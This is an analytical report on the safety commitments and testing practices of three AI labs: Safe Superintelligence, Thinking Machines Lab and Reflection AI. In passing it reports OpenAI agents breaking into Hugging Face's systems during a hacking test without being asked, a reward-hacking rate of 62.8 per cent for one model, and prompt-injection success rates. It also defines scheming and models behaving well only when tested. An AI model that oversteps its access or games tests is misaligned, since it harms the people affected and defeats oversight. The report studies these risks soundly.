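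Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the slowdown that Amodei urged in a September 2026 essay, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Altman also matched Amodei's proposal to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Neither Sutskever nor his company is known to have replied publicly. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reported at the end of November that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wanted laboratories to agree on such limits, with safeguards in place before each step up. Sutskever had suggested a similar cap a year earlier.

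Safe Superintelligence again called itself a straight-shot lab in its joint announcement with NVIDIA on 27 July 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026), eight months after Sutskever's "Maybe". The partnership was to increase the lab's computing power roughly tenfold, and Sutskever said the company had "research that is worthy of scaling up". The two companies described the aim of that research as "robustly aligned" AI, but they did not mention any tests or safeguards for the larger systems the partnership would make possible.

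### What the company has not published

Safe Superintelligence released no research results in its first two years, and for a long time its website offered little beyond the mission statement and a way to apply for a job, according to *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The table lists what is missing from the public record, where it might have been expected to appear, and the latest date the evidence covers.

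| Missing item | Where it does not appear | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Signature of the Seoul commitments | British government's list | Last updated February 2025 |
| Signature of the Code of Practice | European Commission's list | September 2026 |
| Safety framework | METR's count of published frameworks | December 2025 |
| Safety research, or any other research | 机器之心's account of the company | August 2026 |
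| Evaluation results or a named outside tester | Founding statement; announcement with Nvidia | August 2025; July 2026 |
| Agreement with a government testing body | Founding statement; announcement with Nvidia | August 2025; July 2026 |
| Document on governance, such as who can halt a project | Founding statement; announcement with Nvidia | August 2025; July 2026 |

The missing framework is among the best-documented of these gaps because METR looks for frameworks systematically, although its count is now a year old. There is much less evidence about arrangements with testers and governments. A company would not necessarily disclose these in a mission statement or a press release about chips, and Safe Superintelligence may have made some privately. The lack of evaluation results means little while the company has no public model.

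The lack of published safety research is harder to explain, since a company can publish research without having a product. But publishing little is fairly common among neolabs. Singh reports that only slightly more than half of the 29 in The Economist's count had published any code.

Most of what is known about the company's approach to safety therefore comes from Sutskever's conversation with Patel. His central technical idea concerns generalisation, which is how well a system applies what it has learned to new situations. He thinks current models generalise far worse than people do. He suggested that this may be part of what makes alignment difficult, because a model's grasp of human values, and its ability to act on them, may fail in unfamiliar conditions. A system that generalised as reliably as a person might then be easier to align, but he said that nobody could yet tell whether it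 would be. He had ideas about how to improve generalisation but would not describe them, because "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely".

Sutskever also favoured building AI that cares about sentient life, arguing that the AI would itself be sentient and might learn this more easily than caring about humans alone. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, so this might be a poor goal for anyone who wants humans to stay in control. Sutskever agreed that this might not be the best criterion. He wanted companies to have a short list of such ideas to draw on when the time came, but his own company has not published one.

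### Whether a mission can replace a pledge

Neither Sutskever nor his company is known to have explained why it signed nothing. The founding statement does, however, suggest an argument that a company of this kind has no need to:

1. AI companies neglect safety mainly because they are racing to release products.
2. A company without a product is not in that race.
3. Shared pledges mostly concern what a company does when it releases a model.
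4. A company that is not about to release anything therefore has nothing to pledge, and its mission keeps safety first in the meantime.

The point about racing is partly right. A company that sells nothing can delay a training run without losing customers, which is hard for OpenAI or Anthropic. But companies also race to make discoveries. Safe Superintelligence plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible, and Sutskever told Patel that several very powerful AIs would most likely appear at roughly the same time. A lab that expects close rivals has a reason to hurry even if it has no product to launch.

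The Seoul commitments cover not only releases but also risks during training, the security of unreleased weights and the decision to stop development. Safe Superintelligence could make those last three promises today, which weakens the claim that pledges mostly concern releases.

They matter because a model can do harm before it is released. Developers use their models internally to write code and carry out experiments, and a system that speeds up AI research would be most useful to them before release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. No customer had asked them to. In his essay, Amodei cited two warning signs: this incident and early indications that AI was improving itself. If a company kept its best model to itself for years, outsiders would have little chance of noticing a problem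 during that time.

Someone could also steal the model's weights and run the system without whatever monitoring the company has. A thief would gain most from a company whose methods nobody else knows. Globes counted just over 50 employees at Safe Superintelligence in August 2026. A small staff means fewer people who could leak the weights, but also fewer to defend them against a well-funded attacker. The founders list security among the things their business model protects, but freedom from commercial pressure does not prevent theft, and they have not said how they prevent it.

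Investors are a further difficulty, because the company depends on their money in place of revenue. Sutskever said in November 2025 that it had raised $3 billion. Nvidia's investment in July 2026 came together within weeks, according to people briefed on it who spoke to Reuters, whose report appears in CNA's *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever's AI startup, source says*. A month later Globes reported, without naming its sources, that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides is an investor, said publicly that the first model was due in August. Martin Casado, a partner at another investor, Andreessen Horowitz, said publicly that he had been given access to what he called the year's most important new model, though he did not name the developer. No release is known to have followed by the end of November.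 The reports are partly rumour, but they suggest that the company may soon enter the market, and the argument that it has nothing to pledge would then no longer apply.

The mission also depends on very few people. By the time of the interview, the company had lost one of its three founders, Daniel Gross, who had been chief executive. Sutskever told Patel that Meta had offered to buy the company while it was raising money. He refused, but Gross "in some sense said yes" and was the only person from the company to join Meta. Sutskever's refusal is good evidence that he takes the mission seriously, but it also shows how much rested on his decision, since a sale would have put the research in the hands of a large company with products to sell. Companies can abandon shared pledges too, but the public can then compare their conduct with a text they agreed to, whereas Safe Superintelligence could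 change its plan substantially without contradicting anything specific it has published.

The best defense of the company is that publishing little may be a safety measure. If it finds a way to make AI learn as efficiently as people, the method could be dangerous if many people had it. The method might also need much less computing power than today's, so small groups could copy it and governments would find them harder to spot. A lab with such a method would be right not to publish it. But Sutskever has not given safety as his reason for keeping quiet. He spoke only of "circumstances", which could just as well mean competition.

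Secrecy also works only for a limited time. Sutskever expects that when one company releases a system based on a new approach, rivals will learn that something different is possible and try to work out how it was done. He argues that governments and the public will act on AI's risks only after they have seen what it can do, which is hard to reconcile with keeping it secret.

Even if the company is right to guard its methods, it could publish a safety framework without revealing how it trains its models. It could also let evaluators examine its work in confidence. Before investing, Nvidia was given what the companies called "rare access" to the "closely guarded research", so Safe Superintelligence can evidently show its work to an outsider without making it public.

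## Thinking Machines Lab's safety testing outside the shared agreements

Mira Murati's company launched on 18 February 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati launches Thinking Machines Lab* (2025). It does not appear on the latest known lists of signatories to the Seoul commitments (December 2025) or the Code of Practice (September 2026).

Thinking Machines Lab has nevertheless done much of what the pledges ask of a company before a release. In July 2026 it brought in four outside organisations to test its first models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, and it held back Inkling-Small until testing had finished.

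### The promises of February 2025

In its launch statement, Thinking Machines Lab described its approach to safety as empirical and iterative, meaning that it expected to learn from releasing products and watching how people used them. It planned to do three things:

- keep "a high safety bar" by preventing misuse of its released models while leaving users as much freedom as possible;
- share best practices and recipes for building safe AI systems with the rest of the industry;
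- speed up outside research on alignment by sharing code, datasets and model specs, which are documents setting out how a model should behave.

The company attached no dates or quantities to these plans and named no circumstances in which it would hold a model back.

Thinking Machines Lab tested its models for misuse risks before release and wrote rules for people who download them. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids, among other things, using the weights to help make weapons capable of mass casualties, write malicious code or sexualise minors. It also forbids removing the model's safeguards to produce such content. The company can enforce rules like these on Tinker, its customisation service, by cutting off an account, but it can't see what people do with a copy on their own machines. It released Inkling under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't restrict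 what people use the software for, so it is unclear how far the policy binds someone who relies on the licence.

There is less evidence that Thinking Machines Lab has shared best practices. Its main contribution is *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a post of 31 July 2026 that explains how the company tested Inkling and argues for releasing models in stages. The post is only an outline, without enough detail for another developer to repeat the tests. For example, the company thinks that leaving hazardous material out of the training data may be one way to make open models safer, but in its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) it wrote only that it filtered data to remove junk "or to advance safety or other objectives", and did not specify what it removed. One of the outside testers checked Inkling against the company's model spec, but it is unclear whether the spec is public.

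Support for outside research is the promise with the most to show for it. The company already gave researchers credits for its platform, starting at $5,000, and the early awards listed in Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* went to university courses and a computational chemistry lab. At the end of July 2026 it promised grants specifically for safety, and it kept that promise within weeks. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* it offered up to $50,000 in Tinker credits per project and described the work it wanted:

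- training that improves a model's defensive cyber skills more than its offensive ones;
- classifiers that find hazardous documents in very large training sets;
- safeguards that survive later fine-tuning, the further training by which users adapt a model;
- studies of how narrow training can cause misbehaviour far outside the task;
- methods for estimating the worst a model could do after release.

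These are sensible topics, and several of them concern weaknesses in the company's own release assessment.

Applicants for the grants had until 25 September, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grants*, and the company works with the chosen projects for up to six months, so most results are unlikely before spring 2027. Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026), dated 24 August, provides credits but no cash, and unused credits expire after a year. Researchers keep ownership of their work, but if they publish it, they must do so under an open licence. Before publishing anything that uses the company's materials or mentions the company, they must send it a copy and wait for written approval.

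Researchers can spend the credits only on the company's platform, so this clause probably covers nearly every funded project. The company may only want to protect its trademarks and confidential information, and it is not known to have blocked any paper. But the terms don't limit its reasons for refusing, and a funded researcher who found that Inkling's safeguards were easy to break would need the company's permission to publish. Inkling's open weights partly solve this, because a researcher with enough hardware can download the model and study it without a grant.

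Thinking Machines Lab does not pay outsiders who find flaws on their own. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* offers legal protection to people who report security flaws, but excludes problems with the models' behaviour, which people can report by email. The Seoul signatories, by contrast, affirmed the practice of giving outsiders incentives to find and report problems.

### How the company tested Inkling

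Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model that takes text, images and audio as input, on 15 July 2026. It previewed Inkling-Small the same day but withheld the weights while it finished testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*. It released the smaller model on 30 July, according to its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). The fuller account of the testing appeared a day later, when both sets of weights were already public, so outside experts had no chance to question the assessment before the company acted on it.

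Thinking Machines Lab first tested the models internally, in three areas. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN) and for hacking, staff tested the models' knowledge and whether they could apply it in realistic settings. For general misuse, staff requested harmful content directly and also observed how the models behaved when they could use tools and act on their own. The third set of tests paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio, to check whether a model can distinguish between them or simply refuses anything that sounds alarming. The company reported that the results were in line with those of other open-weight models.

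It then gave four organisations early access.

| Tester | What it is | What it tested for |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | Company that supplies training data and evaluations | General misuse that breaks the company's model spec |
| Handshake AI | AI arm of the careers platform Handshake | Harm to vulnerable users: suicide, self-harm, eating disorders, child safety |
| FAR.AI | Non-profit AI safety research group | Dangerous CBRN and hacking abilities |
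| Apollo Research | Evaluator specialising in deceptive AI | Loss of control: scheming, evaluation awareness, sabotage |

A model is scheming when it secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model with this ability could behave well only during tests.

Thinking Machines Lab's external red-teaming was broader than it needed to be just to avoid bad publicity. For that, the company could have stopped after Scale AI and Handshake AI, which covered the subjects that usually cause embarrassing headlines.

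The company reported much less than the testers covered, summarizing the work of all four in one sentence. It wrote that the testers found no capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open models allow "or, where relevant", found safeguards no weaker than those of such models. The company did not say which tester made which finding, how long the testers had, or whether they worked with a version that had no safeguards. The summary may be fair, but it was written by the company rather than the testers.

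In the last step, the company fine-tuned versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then repeated the CBRN and hacking tests. It does not treat refusal as a lasting protection for an open-weight model, because retraining can remove it. The repeated tests should have revealed any dangerous abilities that refusals had masked in the ordinary models. The compliant versions gave no new help with either subject and remained comparable to open-weight models already available.

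This is probably the most useful of the tests, because it copies what an attacker would do first. But it does not cover the worst case. By the company's account, staff trained the models to comply and did not try to make them better at biology or hacking. OpenAI, whose method the company credits, went further in 2025, training its own open-weight models to be as capable as possible in both fields. An attacker with specialist data could do the same to Inkling. In its later call for grant proposals, Thinking Machines Lab said it is poorly understood how risk grows with an attacker's effort.

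### The published scores

The company published figures for two safety benchmarks. FORTRESS, created by Scale AI, has about 500 expert-written prompts designed to elicit help with weapons, political violence and serious crime, each paired with a harmless counterpart. The adversarial score measures how well a model withholds dangerous help, and the benign score measures how readily it answers the harmless versions. StrongREJECT has about 300 forbidden questions and an automatic grader that rates how specific and convincing each answer is, so a model that agrees to help but produces nonsense does not count as dangerous. The company presents all three scores so that higher is better.

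| Model | Weights | FORTRESS adversarial | FORTRESS benign | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | Open | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Open | 77.6% | 90.5% | 98.7% |
| GLM 5.2 | Open | 71.3% | 90.0% | 98.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 65.6% | 97.2% | 99.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 54.1% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 36.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 96.0% | 55.1% | 98.7% |
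| GPT 5.6 Sol | Closed | 82.4% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 65.2% | 98.0% | 98.0% |

All nine models score between 98 and 100 per cent on StrongREJECT, but their scores differ clearly on FORTRESS. There, Inkling resists harmful prompts slightly better than any other open model in the comparison, and better than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, while still answering nearly all the harmless ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the hardest to misuse but did badly on the harmless prompts. Inkling's remaining weakness fits the model card, in which Thinking Machines Lab admits that the model sometimes complies when a user presents a harmful request as role-play or asks for it indirectly. The company advises businesses to add their own filters, such as Meta's Llama Guard.

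By the company's own reasoning, however, these scores matter little in deciding whether to release open weights, because anyone can train the refusals away. The decision depends on what the model can do without them, and the company published its conclusions about that without numbers. The general benchmarks in the model card offer some indirect support for those conclusions. On the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, Inkling scored 63.8 per cent and the open-weight GLM 5.2 scored 82.7. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Inkling scored 29.7 without tools and GLM 5.2 scored 40.1. It is therefore plausible that stronger open models were already available in dangerous fields too, but readers cannot check the company's direct comparison without its numbers.

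The day after the release, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) complained in *Inkling* that the model card was "much shorter than I've come to expect from US AI labs". He found almost nothing of interest in the separate document on training data. The complaint is fair, since the card has only a few paragraphs on safety and mentions synthetic data without naming a source, although Axios reported that the company had used output from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and other open models in the final phase of training. The post of 31 July addressed part of the criticism by naming the testers and describing the fine-tuning study, but it added no numerical test results.

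### Risk measured against other open models

Since neither model was among the most capable in the world, the company based its decision on whether publishing the weights would add "material incremental risk" beyond what existing open-weight models posed. It concluded that this was unlikely.

There is a good case for the rule. An attacker who can already download a stronger model gains nothing from a weaker one, so withholding the weaker one would deprive researchers and businesses of it without protecting anybody. A developer can also measure whether its model is more dangerous than another one without deciding what level of risk is acceptable. METR (2025) noted that there was no consensus or clear framework for making that decision.

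The problem is that the standard of comparison changes with every release. In a hypothetical example, models are scored from 0 to 100 on how much they help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The best open-weight model scores 40, and developers treat an increase of less than 5 points as immaterial. Six releases follow, each scoring 4 points more than the one before. The last column shows what a developer would do under a fixed limit of 50.

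| Release | Best open model so far | New model | Decision under the relative rule | Decision under a fixed limit of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 44 | Release | Release |
| 2 | 44 | 48 | Release | Release |
| 3 | 48 | 52 | Release | Withhold |
| 4 | 52 | 56 | Release | Withhold |
| 5 | 56 | 60 | Release | Withhold |
| 6 | 60 | 64 | Release | Withhold |

Each developer applies the relative rule honestly and finds an increase of only 4 points. By the end, the best open model has risen from 40 to 64, and that 24-point increase is almost five times what any single release may add. A developer that made the same jump in one release would have failed the test. Suppose an untrained person can succeed with a model that scores 60. The fifth release then makes an attack possible, although nobody decided to allow it. If every developer had kept to the fixed limit, open models would have stopped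 at 48.

The relative rule also gives the least careful developer the most influence. If a laboratory that tests nothing publishes a model scoring 60, the rule lets everyone else release models scoring almost 65. One fix would be to compare each new model with those available on a fixed date. The second release in the example would then fail, because it scores 8 points more than the best model available at the start. Thinking Machines has not proposed this, and its account gives no number for "material", so outsiders cannot tell how large an increase it would accept.

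The company anticipated part of the problem. It called a finding that a model does not advance the dangerous frontier "important but not sufficient", and also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, ease of customisation or accessibility could make harmful abilities easier to use. Accessibility has since become more important. Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory even when compressed, far more than a home computer has. By late November the company also had an open-weight model, Inkling 2 Mini, which takes up about 20 gigabytes and runs on a good laptop, according to Xataka's *Hay un modelo de IA local que está causando furor*. In independent tests it matched Qwen3.8-27B, an open model of similar size, so it would probably pass a relative test.

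Thinking Machines Lab accepts that the balance will shift as it approaches the capability frontier and that "our safety approach will need to change with it". That is right, but the company does not explain how close to the frontier it would have to be before changing its approach, or which rule would then apply. In the example above, the risk builds up among open models, which may happen while the best closed models are still well ahead. The question could matter soon, since Axios reported at the launch of Inkling that the company was already training more powerful successors.

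Two ideas in the July post could become part of a different rule. One is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. The company suspects that much hazardous biology depends on protocols and results that a model learns from specific documents, so a developer could leave those documents out of the training data. It cites early research in which such filtering lowered scores on tests of dangerous knowledge and left unrelated abilities intact, but admits that a model with strong general reasoning might work out what the developer had removed.

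The other idea is to widen access in stages. A developer might offer a model to selected users first, then to the public under monitoring, then for fine-tuning on its own servers, and finally publish the weights. Until then, the developer can watch for misuse and withdraw access, and defenders have time to fix weaknesses. The company says that the stages do not lead automatically to open weights and that each should depend on the evidence.

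In November, Thinking Machines Lab tried this with the much more capable Inkling 2 Small. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes a plan to keep the weights closed for a first week on Tinker, until outside testers had finished. This was more cautious than the release of Inkling, whose weights were released on the first day, but a week leaves little time to learn from how people use a model. The company also let the public fine-tune the model before the testing was complete. Before it had the full results, it announced when it would release the weights, as Mistral did with Large 4.

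### The July post beside the Seoul commitments

Thinking Machines described its July post as "a high-level framework, not a complete release standard". The table compares what the company had published by November 2026 with the main requirements of the Seoul text.

| What Seoul signatories promise | What Thinking Machines has published |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment, with outside evaluators where appropriate | Internal tests, four outside testers and a fine-tuning study for Inkling |
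| Set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain them | No thresholds; a comparison with existing open-weight models |
| Describe mitigations that keep risk below the thresholds | Staged access and a use policy, tied to no level of risk |
| Refuse to develop or deploy a model if mitigations cannot do so | No such promise; "stop conditions" to follow |
| Assign roles and resources inside the company | No named roles |
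| Report publicly on how the company carries this out | Model cards and blog posts with few results in figures |

Testing is the company's strongest area, and its weakest is saying in advance what result would stop it. Without a threshold, it can decide how much a test result matters after seeing it. Even so, Thinking Machines is in substance some way ahead of the Seoul signatories that are not known to have published any framework, including Mistral.

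In its post, Thinking Machines Lab said it had not settled what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, how to allow for uncertainty, which changes in capability or accessibility should lead to a pause, or how to measure whether society's defences are ready. It planned to publish a more detailed framework covering evaluations, criteria for access and stop conditions "as we learn from Inkling and future models".

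The company is not known to have published such a document. When it launched Inkling 2 Small on 5 November, it still referred readers to the July post for its approach. Unlike the Seoul signatories, it never accepted a deadline, so the document isn't late.

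## Reflection AI's case that openness serves safety

Reflection AI, like Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, was not on the latest known lists of signatories to the Seoul commitments and the Code of Practice, and no later signature was known by December 2026. Unlike Safe Superintelligence, Reflection AI has published an argument about safety, which is that AI becomes safer when anyone can download a model and examine it.

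Reflection AI did not originally pitch openness. When it emerged from stealth in March 2025, it wanted to build a superintelligent coding system. Turing Post (2026), an AI newsletter, noted that the investor Lightspeed did not mention openness when it announced its funding. Ioannis Antonoglou, the chief technology officer, later told the newsletter that Reflection needed a powerful base model for its reinforcement learning, that the West had no open one, and that his company could provide it. When Reflection announced its first model, Beam, on 5 October 2026, chief executive Misha Laskin made a case for openness based on ownership. "The only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open," he said, as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*. The safety argument may still be right, but Reflection had other reasons to choose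 open weights and would probably have chosen them without it.

### The argument of October 2025

Reflection AI set out its case in *Building Frontier Open Intelligence Accessible to All* (2025) on 9 October, the day it announced its $2 billion funding round. The company argues that a few closed laboratories control the money, computing power and talent, so they also make the critical decisions about safety. With open models, it says, independent researchers could identify risks, develop mitigations and hold systems accountable in ways that closed development rules out. It also rejects "security through obscurity", the practice of protecting a system by hiding how it works.

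Outsiders can learn more from a model they have downloaded than from one they use through a company's service. They can retrain it to see what it does without its refusals, study its internal workings, and rerun an old test on the same version. But researchers don't need the weights for many useful tests. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, launched a public tracker of independent results on 17 benchmarks. It covers closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as open ones, according to *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

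Open weights also leave much hidden. Laskin said in 2025 that Reflection would keep its datasets and full training pipelines mostly private, and Turing Post confirmed after Beam's release that the company had published neither in full. *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text) selected from the web, public data and licensed private datasets. Outsiders cannot search that data for, say, laboratory protocols that would help someone make a pathogen. Turing Post contrasted this with OLMo, a family of models from the non-profit Ai2, which releases much more of what went into them.

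In its argument about mitigations, Reflection cites the history of open software such as Linux. When someone finds a flaw in Linux, developers publish a fix and most users install it, because the flaw endangers their own machines. The same reasoning works for some AI risks, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a model reads. The victim is usually the person running the model, who therefore has good reason to install a better version. The reasoning doesn't work for deliberate misuse, because someone who wants a model's help with a weapon benefits from the flaw and will keep the old copy.

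Holding a developer accountable requires a standard as well as access to its models. Researchers who find that an open model gives dangerous help can publish the finding and embarrass the developer. But in its statement, Reflection named no level of risk that it would refuse to exceed, so researchers could not use such a finding to show that the company had broken its word.

Reflection is right that closed laboratories make most of these decisions in private, even if Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators in. But Reflection also decided on its own to release Beam. Most researchers could examine the weights only after the company had published them, too late to influence a release that nobody can reverse.

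### Weights that nobody can recall

Nobody can repair or withdraw downloaded copies of Beam, and users can train away its refusals, as with Mistral's Large 4 and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling. Reflection conceded part of this in the October 2025 statement, writing that openness "requires confronting the challenges of capable models being widely accessible". It did not mention that a release is permanent or that users can strip out safeguards.

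Gray Swan's results weigh against the idea that outside scrutiny has already made open models safer. The open-weight models in its tracker were generally easier to manipulate than the closed ones. In prompt-injection tests allowing up to 15 attempts, attackers compromised Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon in 2.3 per cent of cases and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 94.3 per cent. Openness may not be the cause, because the companies that build the leading closed models also have more money to spend on safety training. Some closed models also did poorly. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8 per cent for reward hacking, in which a model games a test without doing the task. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, said that businesses that host open models themselves want to know that the models are reasonably aligned by default. The published account of the tracker gives no result for Beam.

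Whether openness makes people safer on balance depends on how capable the model is. A weak model can't do much damage, so the benefits of outside research easily outweigh the risk. That changes if a model can guide an amateur through building a biological weapon, because one successful misuse could do more harm than years of outside research would prevent. Reflection AI aims to build models far more capable than that. On its research page, it calls building superintelligence and making it accessible to everyone "the defining project of our time". The case for openness may hold for Beam but fail for a superintelligent successor, and the company's 2025 statement gave no point at which it would stop publishing weights.

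### What Reflection promised

The company gave three undertakings in October 2025, all phrased as things it was "investing in":

- evaluations to assess a model's capabilities and risks before release;
- security research to protect against misuse;
- responsible deployment standards.

On a literal reading, Reflection committed only to spending money on them. It set no dates and did not describe the standards or say who would do the evaluations.

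Reflection AI is more specific in its recruiting. In *Member of Technical Staff*, an advertisement for a safety post, the company says the new employee will confirm that every release "meets the lab's risk thresholds before it ships" and act as a gatekeeper for open-weight releases. The employee will also run adversarial testing, build automated safety benchmarks and work with the alignment team to turn findings into safeguards. Applicants should be willing to make "high-stakes decisions" about releases and thresholds.

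This is close to the central promise of the Seoul commitments, but it appears in a job advertisement, which is weaker than a promise to the public. The company did not give the thresholds there, or say whether the gatekeeper could overrule the founders.

When it announced Beam a year later, Reflection made promises that are easier to check. It said it would publish the weights in October 2026 under Apache 2.0, the permissive licence Thinking Machines Lab used for Inkling. According to Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests*, it would also publish its safety results in a technical report alongside the weights and open-source its in-house safety tests. Mynavi News reported that a model card and software for running, evaluating and customising Beam would come out the same month.

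### Beam's testing and release

When Reflection announced Beam, the model was still in final red-teaming, and selected users could apply for early access. Reflection had said it would release the weights "later this month". This gave it more room for delay than Mistral had with Large 4 or Thinking Machines Lab had with Inkling 2 Small, because the release could slip by a week or two and still fit that timeframe. It published the weights on 16 October, eleven days after the announcement.

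Help Net Security reported two safety-relevant findings from Beam's training. The model's browsing scores rose during a training phase that included no browsing tasks. Once it had web access, it also began to seek out and query other language models, and to call online services that read text from images. Neither is sinister, but both show that a model can acquire abilities its developers did not train for. Reflection therefore has to test for dangerous abilities, because keeping dangerous tasks out of the training isn't enough to rule them out.

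The press coverage includes no results for biological, chemical or cyber risk and mentions no outside testers. Such results may still exist, because Reflection planned to put them in its technical report and journalists wrote mostly about Beam's speed and cost. A version of the report dated November 2026 is public. Reflection may have released an earlier version with the weights, but the coverage of 16 October does not show whether it did.

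The general scores suggest that Beam added little to what attackers already had. The table gives the figures Reflection published at the announcement. No third party had verified them at the time.

| Open-weight model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | DeepSWE 1.1 (software engineering) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam | 80.1 | 44.4 |
| GLM 5.2 | 81.0 | 44.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3 | not reported |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.6 | 74.2 |

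After the release, Beam scored 30 on the Artificial Analysis index, which placed it tenth among open-weight models and 16 points behind the leader, according to FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about AI companies. Beam would therefore probably pass the relative test that Thinking Machines Lab applied to Inkling. But skill at coding is weak evidence of skill in biology, and the comparison leaves out what the models cost to run. Reflection estimates that Beam needs three to four times less computing power than GLM 5.2 for similar reasoning scores. Part of the saving comes from Beam's design, which uses 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters at a time, against about 40 billion for GLM 5.2 (CNA). The rest must come from writing roughly half as many tokens. The estimate is rough because it ignores the computing power needed to process prompts and serve the model. If it is about right,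 somebody running hundreds of automated attacks could run more of them with Beam for the same money.

Deutscher (2026) reported in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* that, alongside the weights, Reflection released recipes for customising Beam and tools that measure how a customisation changes its capabilities and safety guardrails. A business adapting Beam for customer service, for example, could use the tools to check that it still refuses dangerous requests. The recipes also make it easier to deliberately train the refusals away, and someone doing that could use the same tools to confirm that it had worked. Deutscher did not say whether these tools are the in-house safety tests that Reflection had promised to open-source.

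*Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) compared Beam's licence with Meta's for Muse Spark Open, released a day earlier. Meta requires products to display the model's name, and larger companies need a separate agreement to sell access to the model. Those terms are mostly commercial, but Meta at least learns from the separate agreements who is selling its model. Reflection gave up that information when it chose Apache 2.0.

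### How Reflection merged a safety model into Beam

Reflection did not add safety training to the end of Beam's other training. It trained two specialists from the same starting model, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. It then used both to teach a single student model, which became Beam. The method, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, appears in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) and works as follows:

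1. The student receives a task and writes several complete answers itself.
2. The training system assigns each answer to one teacher, depending on the type of task.
3. At every token in the answer, the system compares the student's probabilities for all possible next tokens with the teacher's.
4. It adjusts the student to reduce the average difference.

"On-policy" means the student learns from its own answers instead of copying the teacher's. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) summarizes this as "the student writes and the teachers grade every token". The student therefore gets corrections in the situations its own answers lead to, including its mistakes.

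The measure of difference is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p is the student's probability for a token v and q the teacher's, it is the sum over the whole vocabulary:

D = Σ p(v) × ln( p(v) / q(v) )

In an invented example, a user asks how to make a poison, and the next token starts either an answer or a refusal. The student gives answering a probability of 60 per cent and refusing 40, while the safety teacher gives 5 and 95. The divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.05) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.95), or about 1.14. If training moves the student to 10 and 90 per cent, the divergence falls to about 0.02. The penalty is large when the student gives a high probability to something to which the teacher gives a very low one, so the method strongly discourages answers the safety teacher would almost never give.

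There are good engineering reasons for this. *MOPD* (2026), a study of the technique by researchers at the Chinese company Xiaomi, says that other ways of combining several abilities in one model are inefficient or lose performance. Reflection also points out that it can train and evaluate each specialist separately before combining them.

The method leaves some safety gaps. Good results for the safety specialist don't automatically carry over to Beam, which learned from two teachers and may have learned imperfectly, so Reflection has to test the merged model as well. If coding and agent tasks go mostly to the agentic specialist, the safety specialist will rarely correct Beam when a harmful request comes up halfway through a long coding job, and people are most likely to use Beam for such jobs. Distillation may teach Beam to refuse more reliably, but it gives no obvious protection against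 someone who retrains it.

### Agreements with governments

Reflection has close ties to the American government. According to FutureSearch, it signed an agreement in May 2026 covering 17 national laboratories under the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to apply AI to scientific research. It also agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, as other leading laboratories did. In March, the US government brokered a deal for Reflection to help South Korea develop its own AI, according to The Daily Upside's *Reflection Wants to Deliver America’s Most Powerful Open-Weight AI*. The project includes a 250-megawatt data centre with Shinsegae, a retail group. FutureSearch describes all of these as memoranda with no price attached.

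None of these accounts mentions safety testing as a condition, and neither does The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection unveils open AI model to rival China offerings* (2026), which presents the Korean deal as part of an American effort to export AI and limit the spread of Chinese alternatives. The agreements may still contain such conditions, since press reports on these deals tend to focus on money and capacity. The Pentagon also vets software before allowing it on classified networks, but this review mainly protects the network and would not show whether a member of the public could misuse the same model.

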